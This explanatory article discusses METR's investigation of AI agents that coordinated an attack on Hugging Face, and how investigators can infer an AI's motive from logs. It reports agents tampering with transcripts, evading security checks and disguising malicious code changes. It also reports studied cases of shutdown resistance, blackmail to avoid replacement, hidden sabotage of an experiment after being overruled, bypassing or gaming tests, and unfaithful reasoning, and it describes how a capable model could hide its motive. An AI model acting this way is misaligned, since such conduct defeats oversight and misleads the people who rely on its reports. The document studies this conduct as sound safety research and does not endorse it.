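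A few agents held back, but this was rare. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the message board for consent. An agent that had played a leading part in the attack vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving up access), and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that thought of warning a human, but none of them followed through, including one that reasoned, "We can notify? No user."

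The agents put considerable effort into concealment. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Whenever the investigators saw agents explain why, the aim was to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and METR considered even the clearest examples fairly weak.

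Fooling a program is harder to separate from fooling a person than this summary suggests. In one of those examples, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". That description would have misled an employee who read it, whether or not the agent had an employee in mind. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that their own search for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, but the search was still running.

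### Gaps and alterations in the data

The investigators began with much poorer data than they finished with. On their first visit to OpenAI, at the end of July, they received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems.

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could identify which agent wrote the message for only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the dataset contained roughly 30% of agent activity. The investigators therefore wrote the first two drafts of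 their report without records of most of the relevant activity, as they warned in both.

OpenAI responded by inviting them back in mid-August and giving them a much larger set, which it had assembled with a simple search for ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the message board. Together with the earlier transcripts, this made about 1,300. The investigators repeated the test on 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July:

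| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity that week, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. A result of 93 successes in a sample of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%.

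Most of the transcripts were incomplete. Some stopped before the agent had finished, and others had gaps where a technical reset had wiped recent activity. Two of the untraced messages came from an agent that had lost part of its history in such a reset. In its later reasoning, the agent described seeing messages under its name that it did not remember sending.

Gaps of this size matter little for common behaviour. If 90% of agents joined an attack, losing a tenth of the activity would hardly change that finding. The gaps matter more for something that only one or two agents did, or when the missing parts have something in common. For instance, agents submit their results at the end of a run, and some endings were missing. This is partly why the investigators could not establish which cheating methods agents actually used when they submitted.

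The test could also miss an agent that took part without using the board, because the messages came from the board and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts for mentioning it. The investigators found that agents also exchanged information elsewhere, including through outside services, but judged from their searches that this was a small minority of the relevant communication.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They argued that if agents had managed to falsify records on a larger scale, some cases of intermediate severity should have turned up too. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how good the search was, and the first search for deception missed the falsified entries. The investigators found them on the third visit, after following up an earlier result. Even the improved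 search missed cases they knew about from other evidence, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

OpenAI took the snapshot of the message board on 20 July, and agents may have altered messages before then. By 19 July, they had obtained administrator permissions on the system that hosted the board, which would probably have let them edit or delete messages. The investigators had seen agents try this earlier and fail, but knew of no strong reason for them to want to. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the snapshot in any important way, but could not rule this out because they had no transcripts from after 13 July. A hash computed on 20 July would not have revealed earlier changes, since these would already have been part of the data.

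OpenAI told the investigators that it had not removed anything from the transcripts. They noticed no sign that it had, but they could not search OpenAI's systems to confirm this. They also saw just one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI erased the first message board, and had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the ten days before that date.

### AI models as reviewers

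If the transcripts averaged three million tokens (an illustrative figure), 1,300 of them would contain nearly three billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about a century of full-time work to finish.

The investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. These "analysis agents" searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, rated what they found from one to five, and wrote reports on the most important examples.

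Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are more errors it has not caught.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its account of the malicious change with the bland description did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first account might have overstated the concern, because the agent that made the change had approval from the message board and possibly from the repository's owner. The board's approval did not authorize the change, since it came from other agents engaged in the same attack.

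GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Almost all the others ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI called its highly persistent internal model. Critics objected that a model with a record of cooperating with other agents against its users' wishes was a poor choice to investigate that cooperation. The investigators shared this worry. They noticed no case of an analysis agent lying to them, but were not confident that they would have detected one. They also thought that reading the transcripts might have made the idea of colluding more prominent to the model.

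An analyst that makes excuses for agents is likely to miss deception, so the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people deserves the most caution. The finding that agents knew the attack was out of bounds is more reliable, because it goes against the analysts' bias and rests partly on quotations from the agents' reasoning that people have read.

The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, but didn't have time to read and include many of the results from several of them, including the last search for agents evading security checks in sophisticated ways. They believed that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors.

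### Terms of access at OpenAI

The team was two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR. OpenAI originally invited them for two days, then had them back twice, for a total of six days on site between 29 July and 16 August. It also raised the limit on how fast they could process data to ten times its original level. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

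OpenAI set the period that the investigation could cover, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the exercise itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were.

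The investigators had no access to the research model that about 95% of the agents were running. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but could not test it in a similar situation.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators were able to say whether OpenAI had removed anything that mattered, and they reported that, apart from omissions marked in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

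METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in computing credits. It was unusually open about its incentives, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it had known its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

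### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics thought that the investigation could not be called independent on these terms. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and the model that analysed it, and had the right to cut the text. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. One critic preferred the way the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require companies to submit to similar investigations after serious incidents. Another argued that the investigators should have withdrawn once they saw that agents were already coordinating at the start of the permitted period, because whatever explained the attack had probably happened earlier.

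METR answered the complaint about scope mainly by listing the topics it had not been allowed to examine and by not claiming to have explained why the behaviour arose. It also argued that bringing in outside researchers early was very valuable, and that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had set an excellent precedent. The growth of the dataset supports part of this defence, because the investigators measured what was missing, told OpenAI, and eventually received most of it. They also published findings unfavourable to OpenAI, such as the number of agents that knowingly joined the attack.

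The critics are right, however, that this depended on OpenAI's cooperation. When the investigators asked for broader data on 3 August, OpenAI first chose to go ahead without it because collecting it would have taken much longer. OpenAI supplied most of the data about two weeks later, but the agreement gave the investigators no right to insist on it. The concern about money is less convincing. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and the computing credits were worth less than 1% of that. An organisation that studies unreleased models can find other donors much more easily than it can find another way to get access to OpenAI.

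The investigation is good evidence for what agents on the message board did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's conduct, which the investigators had agreed not to assess. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before both reports came out on the same day, and the agreement did not cover checking OpenAI's claims, so neither report confirms the other.

### What METR says investigators need

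On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what an investigation should involve. It wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to examine the most serious ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

As The Decoder summarised the proposal, investigators should first establish the nature of the misbehaviour, including whether the agents would have gone further under different conditions. They should then look for its causes. Did particular training runs reward it, did it appear suddenly, and would the developer's planned remedies deal with the cause? Answering all this could take weeks or months, so METR suggested that a narrower inquiry could provide basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was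 of this narrower kind, and it fell well short of the full proposal:

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Investigators can run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| They have complete transcripts, or can recreate the incident | They had a bit over 90% of the board's activity for one week |
| They can interview staff | They spoke with nine researchers |
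| They can search training data for similar incidents | The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |
| Ideally, researchers retrain models without parts of the data to see what changes | The agreement excluded this too |

Most of the missing items would help explain why the agents behaved as they did. Transcripts can show that agents cheated when given impossible tasks. To learn whether training had taught them to cheat, an investigator would need the training records to check how often similar cheating earned a good score.

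### METR's access to Anthropic

By 23 November 2026, METR had not published a report on its separate investigation of the Claude incidents. The latest publications it listed on that date were two pieces of other work on Anthropic. There are therefore no published findings yet about how complete Anthropic's records of those incidents were or how much of the records the investigators could see. METR's other recent work at the company does show what kind of access it has had.

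The lightest arrangement was for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or block its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

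Anthropic offered much deeper access in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said it wanted to narrow the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of outside evaluators. It also expects evaluators, among other things, to own no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, the investigators at OpenAI seem more independent financially than operationally, since they relied on OpenAI for their data, their main analytical tool and permission to enter the building.

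Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, and soon used it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

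This is a real concern for a company with competitors, and METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were uncertain about it. Deeper access improved the evaluators' knowledge, but outside readers can't weigh those interpretations themselves and have to rely on METR's judgement.

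OpenAI has also extended outside access since the summer, signing agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of that promise.

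## Why one logged action fits several motives

Even a complete and accurate transcript can leave an agent's motive open. Take the earlier example of a model that deletes the code that monitors its actions, and suppose that someone had asked it to speed up a slow program. It could have deleted the code for at least five reasons:

- It wanted to escape oversight.
- It was confused about the code and took it for something left over that was slowing the program down.
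- It misread an instruction. Someone had told it to remove whatever the program did not need, and it thought that included the monitor.
- It was overzealous. It knew the developer would object, but gave more weight to making the program fast.
- It believed it was in a simulation, where deleting the monitor would harm nobody or might even be the expected solution.

Some of these explanations are hard to class as either guilty or innocent. If an overzealous agent knew the developer would object, its action was misaligned even if it had no interest in escaping oversight. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* nevertheless lists excess zeal among its benign explanations. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes took aggressive steps that users would not have endorsed. Anthropic's investigation suggested that the model's drive to complete users' goals had outweighed the risks of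 its actions. This finding is reassuring about whether the model had secret plans, but not about whether it will follow a rule that gets in its way.

The five explanations above also don't cover every case, so a reviewer who chooses only among them can miss the right one. In one case, testers planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic in web search results, and Claude Opus 4.5 then made up search results. The model seemed to be deceiving the user, but a closer look showed that it had taken the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. It had learned in training to ignore such attacks.

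### How far an action should change an investigator's mind

An action alone can't establish a motive. The log records that the agent deleted the code but not why, and several motives would each lead some agents to do this. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. So if agents with quite different motives would often delete the code, the deletion can't settle which motive this agent had.

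Some logged behaviour is harder to explain as a mistake. An agent can easily make one wrong deletion by accident, but it is unlikely to make a long series of mistakes that all serve the same purpose. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the target was out of bounds and then carried on, so confusion is an unlikely explanation for what they did.

Investigators can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to work out how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that an explanation is true. They multiply their starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false.

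The numbers in this example are invented. Before reading about the deletion, the investigators put the probability of a knowing violation at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. They think an agent set on a knowing violation would delete the monitoring code in 40% of runs, and other agents would do so in 10%. The deletion is therefore four times as likely under a knowing violation.

Odds after the deletion: 1/99 × 4 = 4/99

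Probability of a knowing violation: 4 ÷ (4 + 99) ≈ 4%

The investigators then read the agent's final report, which lists every change except the deletion. They think 40% of knowing violators would leave out the deletion, compared with 2% of other agents, which would make the omission twenty times as likely from a knowing violator.

Odds after the omission as well: 4/99 × 20 = 80/99

Probability of a knowing violation: 80 ÷ (80 + 99) ≈ 45%

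An alarming action has moved the investigators from 1% to only 4%, and even with an apparent attempt at concealment, a knowing violation is slightly less likely than not. Someone who started with different odds would read the same two clues very differently:

| Probability at the start | After the deletion | After the omission as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 1% | 4% | 45% |
| 10% | 31% | 90% |

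Multiplying the two ratios works only if the clues are independent given the motive, meaning that among agents with the same motive, those that delete the code must be just as likely as the rest to leave something out of their reports. That could easily be false. A confused agent that took the monitor for clutter might both delete it and fail to mention it because it thought the code was unimportant. Suppose 10% of innocent agents that delete the code also leave it out of the report, instead of 2%. The omission is then only four times as likely under a knowing violation, and the final probability falls from 45% to about 14%.

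Dependence can also strengthen a case. If 80% of knowing violators that delete the code also hide the deletion, and the rate for innocent agents that delete it stays at 2%, the ratio is 40 and the probability rises to about 62%. The ratio depends on how often each kind of agent would hide the deletion after making it.

### Concealment as a clue

In experiments, models have taken the same unauthorised action with and without hiding it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI company as research agents. In each scenario, the agent had objected to a planned experiment and its project lead had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one of these 11, the model altered the experiment so that it would have no effect, reported that the experiment had completed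 successfully, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time. A log of only the changes to the experiment would not have shown whether the interference was disclosed or hidden. Even when Gemini hid its interference, it may have done so because it thought it was in a simulation, since it wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicion made little visible difference to how often it did so, though the numbers are small.

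A model may also omit an explanation out of habit. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks that included a test contradicting the rest of the task. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 attempts by adjusting its program to satisfy the bad test, and it never explained the conflict. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 attempts, but in 70 of them it explained the problem and asked the team to correct the test.

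If Kimi K3 says nothing about a conflict like this, investigators have some reason to ask why. Silence from Gemini 3.6 Flash is much less informative, because that model never mentions such conflicts. If investigators calculate a ratio of twenty from one model's behaviour, the ratio for another model might be close to one.

### Shutdown resistance

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. The cases were chosen to show that this can happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often such explanations are correct. They are useful as examples of the kind of evidence that can separate one motive from another.

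In the best-known case, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown and kept working, which looked like self-preservation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspected that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. They changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so a run was noncompliant if the model even briefly looked around the computer first.

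| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| Same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

Gemini complied every time it faced replacement, which is when a model that wanted to survive should have resisted most. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In the version with 84% compliance, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, although its results did not rule out a mild preference for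 survival.

Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The wording and position of the instruction affected the results, and Google DeepMind found Palisade's clarified instructions less effective than its own. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

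Neither team attributes the resistance to shutdown to a wish to survive, and the title of Palisade's paper points to unfinished tasks as the cause. People still disagree about how reassuring this is. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model that prevents its own shutdown to finish a task is doing what safety researchers have long feared, since staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. Developers can forbid this in one prompt, but they can't list every harmful step that might help with some task. Another commenter replied that the experiment showed only a model pursuing its current task, with no sign of a general tendency to preserve itself.

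Even if a model acted to finish its task, someone reading the log cannot rule out that it knowingly broke an instruction. Ambiguity is a good excuse when two instructions conflict and neither clearly takes priority, but a poor one when the instructions explicitly forbid interfering with a shutdown and the model does so in almost every run.

### Blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) studied 16 models. In its scenario, a model at a fictional company read emails showing that it faced replacement and that an employee who stood in its way was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in 96% of runs in one version of the scenario.

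Later experiments found that small features of the prompt had a large effect. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

The result is strong evidence that the instruction contributed to the blackmail. It is weaker evidence against self-preservation as the motive, because a prompt to think about the future might bring out a motive that was already there. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation.

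*Thought Branches* (2025) tested which sentences in the models' written reasoning influenced their choices by removing sentences and letting the models continue. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, and the models soon stopped restating them. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. The models may therefore have written about survival to justify a choice they were already going to make.

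Together, the two findings make a simple survival motive less plausible, but they don't explain why the models were willing to blackmail anyone. A person nudged into blackmail by a badly worded instruction has still committed blackmail, and few developers would want to release a model so easily nudged.

### An unauthorised disclosure with several motives

Some actions have no single explanation. Aditya and Gerson, two researchers who study models' motives, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added concerns about the surveillance to the email, although its job was to make the pitch as compelling as possible.

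The researchers replaced the review with a mundane document, and the disclosures stopped. They then removed possible reasons to disclose one at a time. Removing the ethical content reduced disclosure from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of removing any other single reason, such as legal risk or harm to investors. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together.

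The recipient also affected how often the model disclosed the concerns. It did so in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If ethics alone explained the disclosures, the rate for the regulator should have been higher. Concern for people with money at stake seems to have influenced the model too.

The model's explanations were a poor guide to its motives because it gave many reasons at once, and the reason it gave most often was not the most influential. Removing reasons one at a time could also mislead the researchers. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after they had removed several stronger reasons, so an investigator who tested each reason separately would have wrongly ruled out the country.

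### When the innocent explanation fails

Behaviour during a test can also count as evidence against a model. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, and described them as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated reruns the model often continued the attack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that nothing is real.

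This shows that a reviewer should not accept a model's explanation, innocent or guilty, just because the model wrote it down. It does not prove that Mythos 5 meant to harm anyone.

### How model forensics tests a motive

Researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper that accompanies *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, tests a simple method in six environments where models behave in concerning ways.

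The investigators first read the model's written reasoning in many runs to collect possible explanations. They then work out what each explanation predicts in an untested situation, edit the instructions or the environment to create it, run the model again, and compare the results with the predictions. Since nobody can look up a model's true motive, they rely on agreement among several experiments with different weaknesses.

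Bayes' rule explains why an explanation's predictions need to be specific. Almost any explanation for a model's cheating predicts that it will cheat again in the same situation, so seeing it cheat again hardly favours one over another. A correct prediction is much better evidence for an explanation if rival explanations make that result unlikely. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and telling it to stop had little effect. When the researchers made it play against a human, it stopped cheating almost entirely. This change would be surprising if the model had a fixed disposition to win by any means.

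In the most detailed published example, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add a type checker, a program that finds places where code uses the wrong kind of data, to an existing software library. The checker had to run every time someone saved a change to the project. The library already contained many errors, so the checker blocked Kimi from saving its own work. Kimi could either fix all the errors, as its instructions required, or bypass the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

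Its reasoning suggested laziness. It contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and "My approach is more proper than the user's". The researchers derived two predictions to find out whether Kimi was really avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task:

- A model avoiding effort should take fewer shortcuts when there is less to do. The workaround rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors.
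- A model that mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone should sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation as an outsider. Kimi never did.

These results are good evidence of laziness, because confusion about the task would not obviously depend on the number of errors. They don't show whether Kimi knew the user would object.

To test whether Kimi knew it had done something wrong, the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. A narrow review would miss the shortcut. If Kimi knew, they expected it to choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing the errors. They saw no such pattern, and concluded that they had found real laziness but no substantial evidence of misalignment.

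That conclusion is suitably cautious, because failing to find concealment is weaker evidence than finding it. In the invented example above, 40% of knowing violators and 2% of other agents hide the deletion, so 60% of knowing violators and 98% of other agents report it honestly, a ratio of about 0.6. An honest report would lower the probability of a knowing violation from about 4% to about 2.4%, whereas an omission would raise it to 45%.

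The researchers also listed ways their test could have gone wrong. Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the review options, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to deceive anyone. The last possibility matters most for classifying the action, because a model can know that the user would object without trying to hide anything. Kimi's remark that its approach was "more proper than the user's" suggests that it had at least noticed that its approach differed from the user's.

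Edits can mislead investigators too. Removing one reason may have no effect while another remains, as with Myanmar and Sweden. An edit may also remove only part of its target or accidentally change something else. The researchers therefore recommend treating a failed prediction as a sign that the experiment may be flawed, unless there is good reason to think the experiment would have produced the predicted result if the explanation were true. This is sensible, but an investigator could use it to dismiss every result that contradicts a favourite theory.

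One way to check the method is to try it on cases where the answer is known. The researchers suggest creating two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake, and seeing whether a forensic report can distinguish them.

### The comparison with ape language research

A broader criticism is that researchers look for bad motives in ways that make them likely to find some. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Such stories excited researchers and journalists, but nobody had established how often apt combinations of signs would turn up by chance.

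The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with high hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and when he systematically reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Much of Nim's signing consisted of repeated requests for things like oranges, with little or no grammar.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, see the same faults in studies of scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

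Another reason is missing controls. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. This result fits instruction-following as well as it fits any more worrying explanation. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same behavior in a mundane scenario instead of a menacing one. If a model chooses inconsistently between two desserts when its instructions conflict, conflicting instructions may also explain why it chooses inconsistently between finishing a task and shutting down.

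They also object to descriptions that assume the conclusion. A model that fails to mention something may not have deceived anyone, since deception requires knowing the truth. They compare models to actors, who can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone offstage.

The criticism was fair for many of the experiments it addressed, and it applies to logs as well. A reviewer who picks the most striking sentence from a million-word transcript can easily find one that seems to show intent, even if it was produced by chance. The criticism is weaker against the incidents of 2026, because nobody wrote a story designed to bring out bad behaviour and investigators could count how many agents behaved in the same way. The actor comparison is also less reassuring when an agent has real tools. Playing a role may help explain what the agent did, but any harm it caused is real and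 still has to be dealt with.

In April 2026, other researchers at AISI tried to meet these standards in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026). They registered their plan in advance and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. They call behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because "misaligned" suggests that a model's values differ from people's, and their observations could often be explained in other ways.

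Järviniemi and colleagues also tried to avoid circular analysis. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario that contains a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably reduce misbehaviour even if the threat had no special importance, because they tuned the rest of the scenario to work with it. To reduce this problem, the team tested their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and randomly chosen models.

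Järviniemi and colleagues then varied twelve features independently. Six of these, such as a threat of replacement or whether the forbidden action would achieve anything, should matter to an agent that is strategically pursuing a goal. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, had no connection with strategy. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well. The researchers acknowledge that the division was partly a judgement call, but the result counts equally against treating every unsanctioned action as calculated and dismissing them all as noise.

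### The cost of waiting for proof

If investigators must rule out every innocent explanation before a company responds, a model that is working against its developer could keep running for months. Summerfield and colleagues considered the objection that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming, and answered that the importance of an outcome should not affect how people assess the evidence for it, and that research which isn't credible harms the whole field. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes a point similar to the second, that sensational stories make a later, genuine case harder to believe.

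Both sides can be right, because deciding what to believe is different from deciding what to do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ignoring a real case of subversion would cost a company 50 units, and that a response would prevent the whole loss. Making the agent ask for approval before it deletes anything costs 1 unit, so it is worthwhile if the probability of subversion is above 1 in 50, or 2%. Withdrawing the model costs 20 units, so it is worthwhile only above 40%. In the earlier example, the deletion alone puts the probability at 4%, which is enough to justify requiring approval. The omission raises it to 45%, which is just enough to justify withdrawal. The company could act in both cases without claiming that the model was scheming.

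A more capable model could make its motive harder to infer by choosing actions that have an innocent explanation. It might delete monitoring code only after someone had asked it to tidy up, when innocent agents often delete the same code. The likelihood ratio would then be close to one, so the log would barely change investigators' view of the motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that genuine cases will be especially hard to prove for this reason.

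Many small clues can still add up. Suppose each of twenty deletions is 1.2 times more likely under a knowing violation than otherwise. If the deletions are independent given the motive, all twenty together are about 38 times more likely, which would raise a starting probability of 1% to about 28%. But deletions by the same model are unlikely to be independent, since one bad habit could produce all twenty. Investigators would learn more by checking whether the model deletes more often when it has reason to think nobody is watching, which a habit of tidying up would not explain.

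## What a model's written reasoning shows about its intent

Agents often write down a reason before they act, so written reasoning is the part of a log most like testimony. It is good evidence of a model's intent if the model has access to its own reasons, writes them down, and has not learned in training to shape what it writes.

If all three conditions hold, line five of the invented billing transcript shows that the agent considered the employee's rule and decided that it covered only changes. But the agent might have settled on the invoices before it wrote that argument. It might have had another, unstated reason, such as saving effort. Or it might have learned that explaining a rule away earns better scores than admitting to breaking it.

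Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the model's answer or action. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three kinds of unfaithful reasoning. A model can settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. It can rely on the extra computation that comes with writing more text, while the words describe something else. It can also hide information in its choice or order of words, which is known as steganography.

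Each way that written reasoning can mislead needs its own test. Researchers check for justifications written after the fact by planting something in the prompt that sways the answer and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it. They check whether the words matter by altering or deleting some of them and seeing whether the model does worse. They check for hidden information by rewording the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning, since a drop in performance would suggest that the exact wording mattered. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports results from a full set of such tests.

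There is good evidence that models sometimes write justifications for answers they have already chosen. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found after-the-fact justifications on standard test questions, without any trick in the prompt. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when asked the reverse, and give a different argument each time. A justification written after the choice can still be true, but investigators can't assume that it is.

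### The hint experiments

The best-known tests of faithfulness use hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a professor favoured the answer, and another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged that influence in its reasoning.

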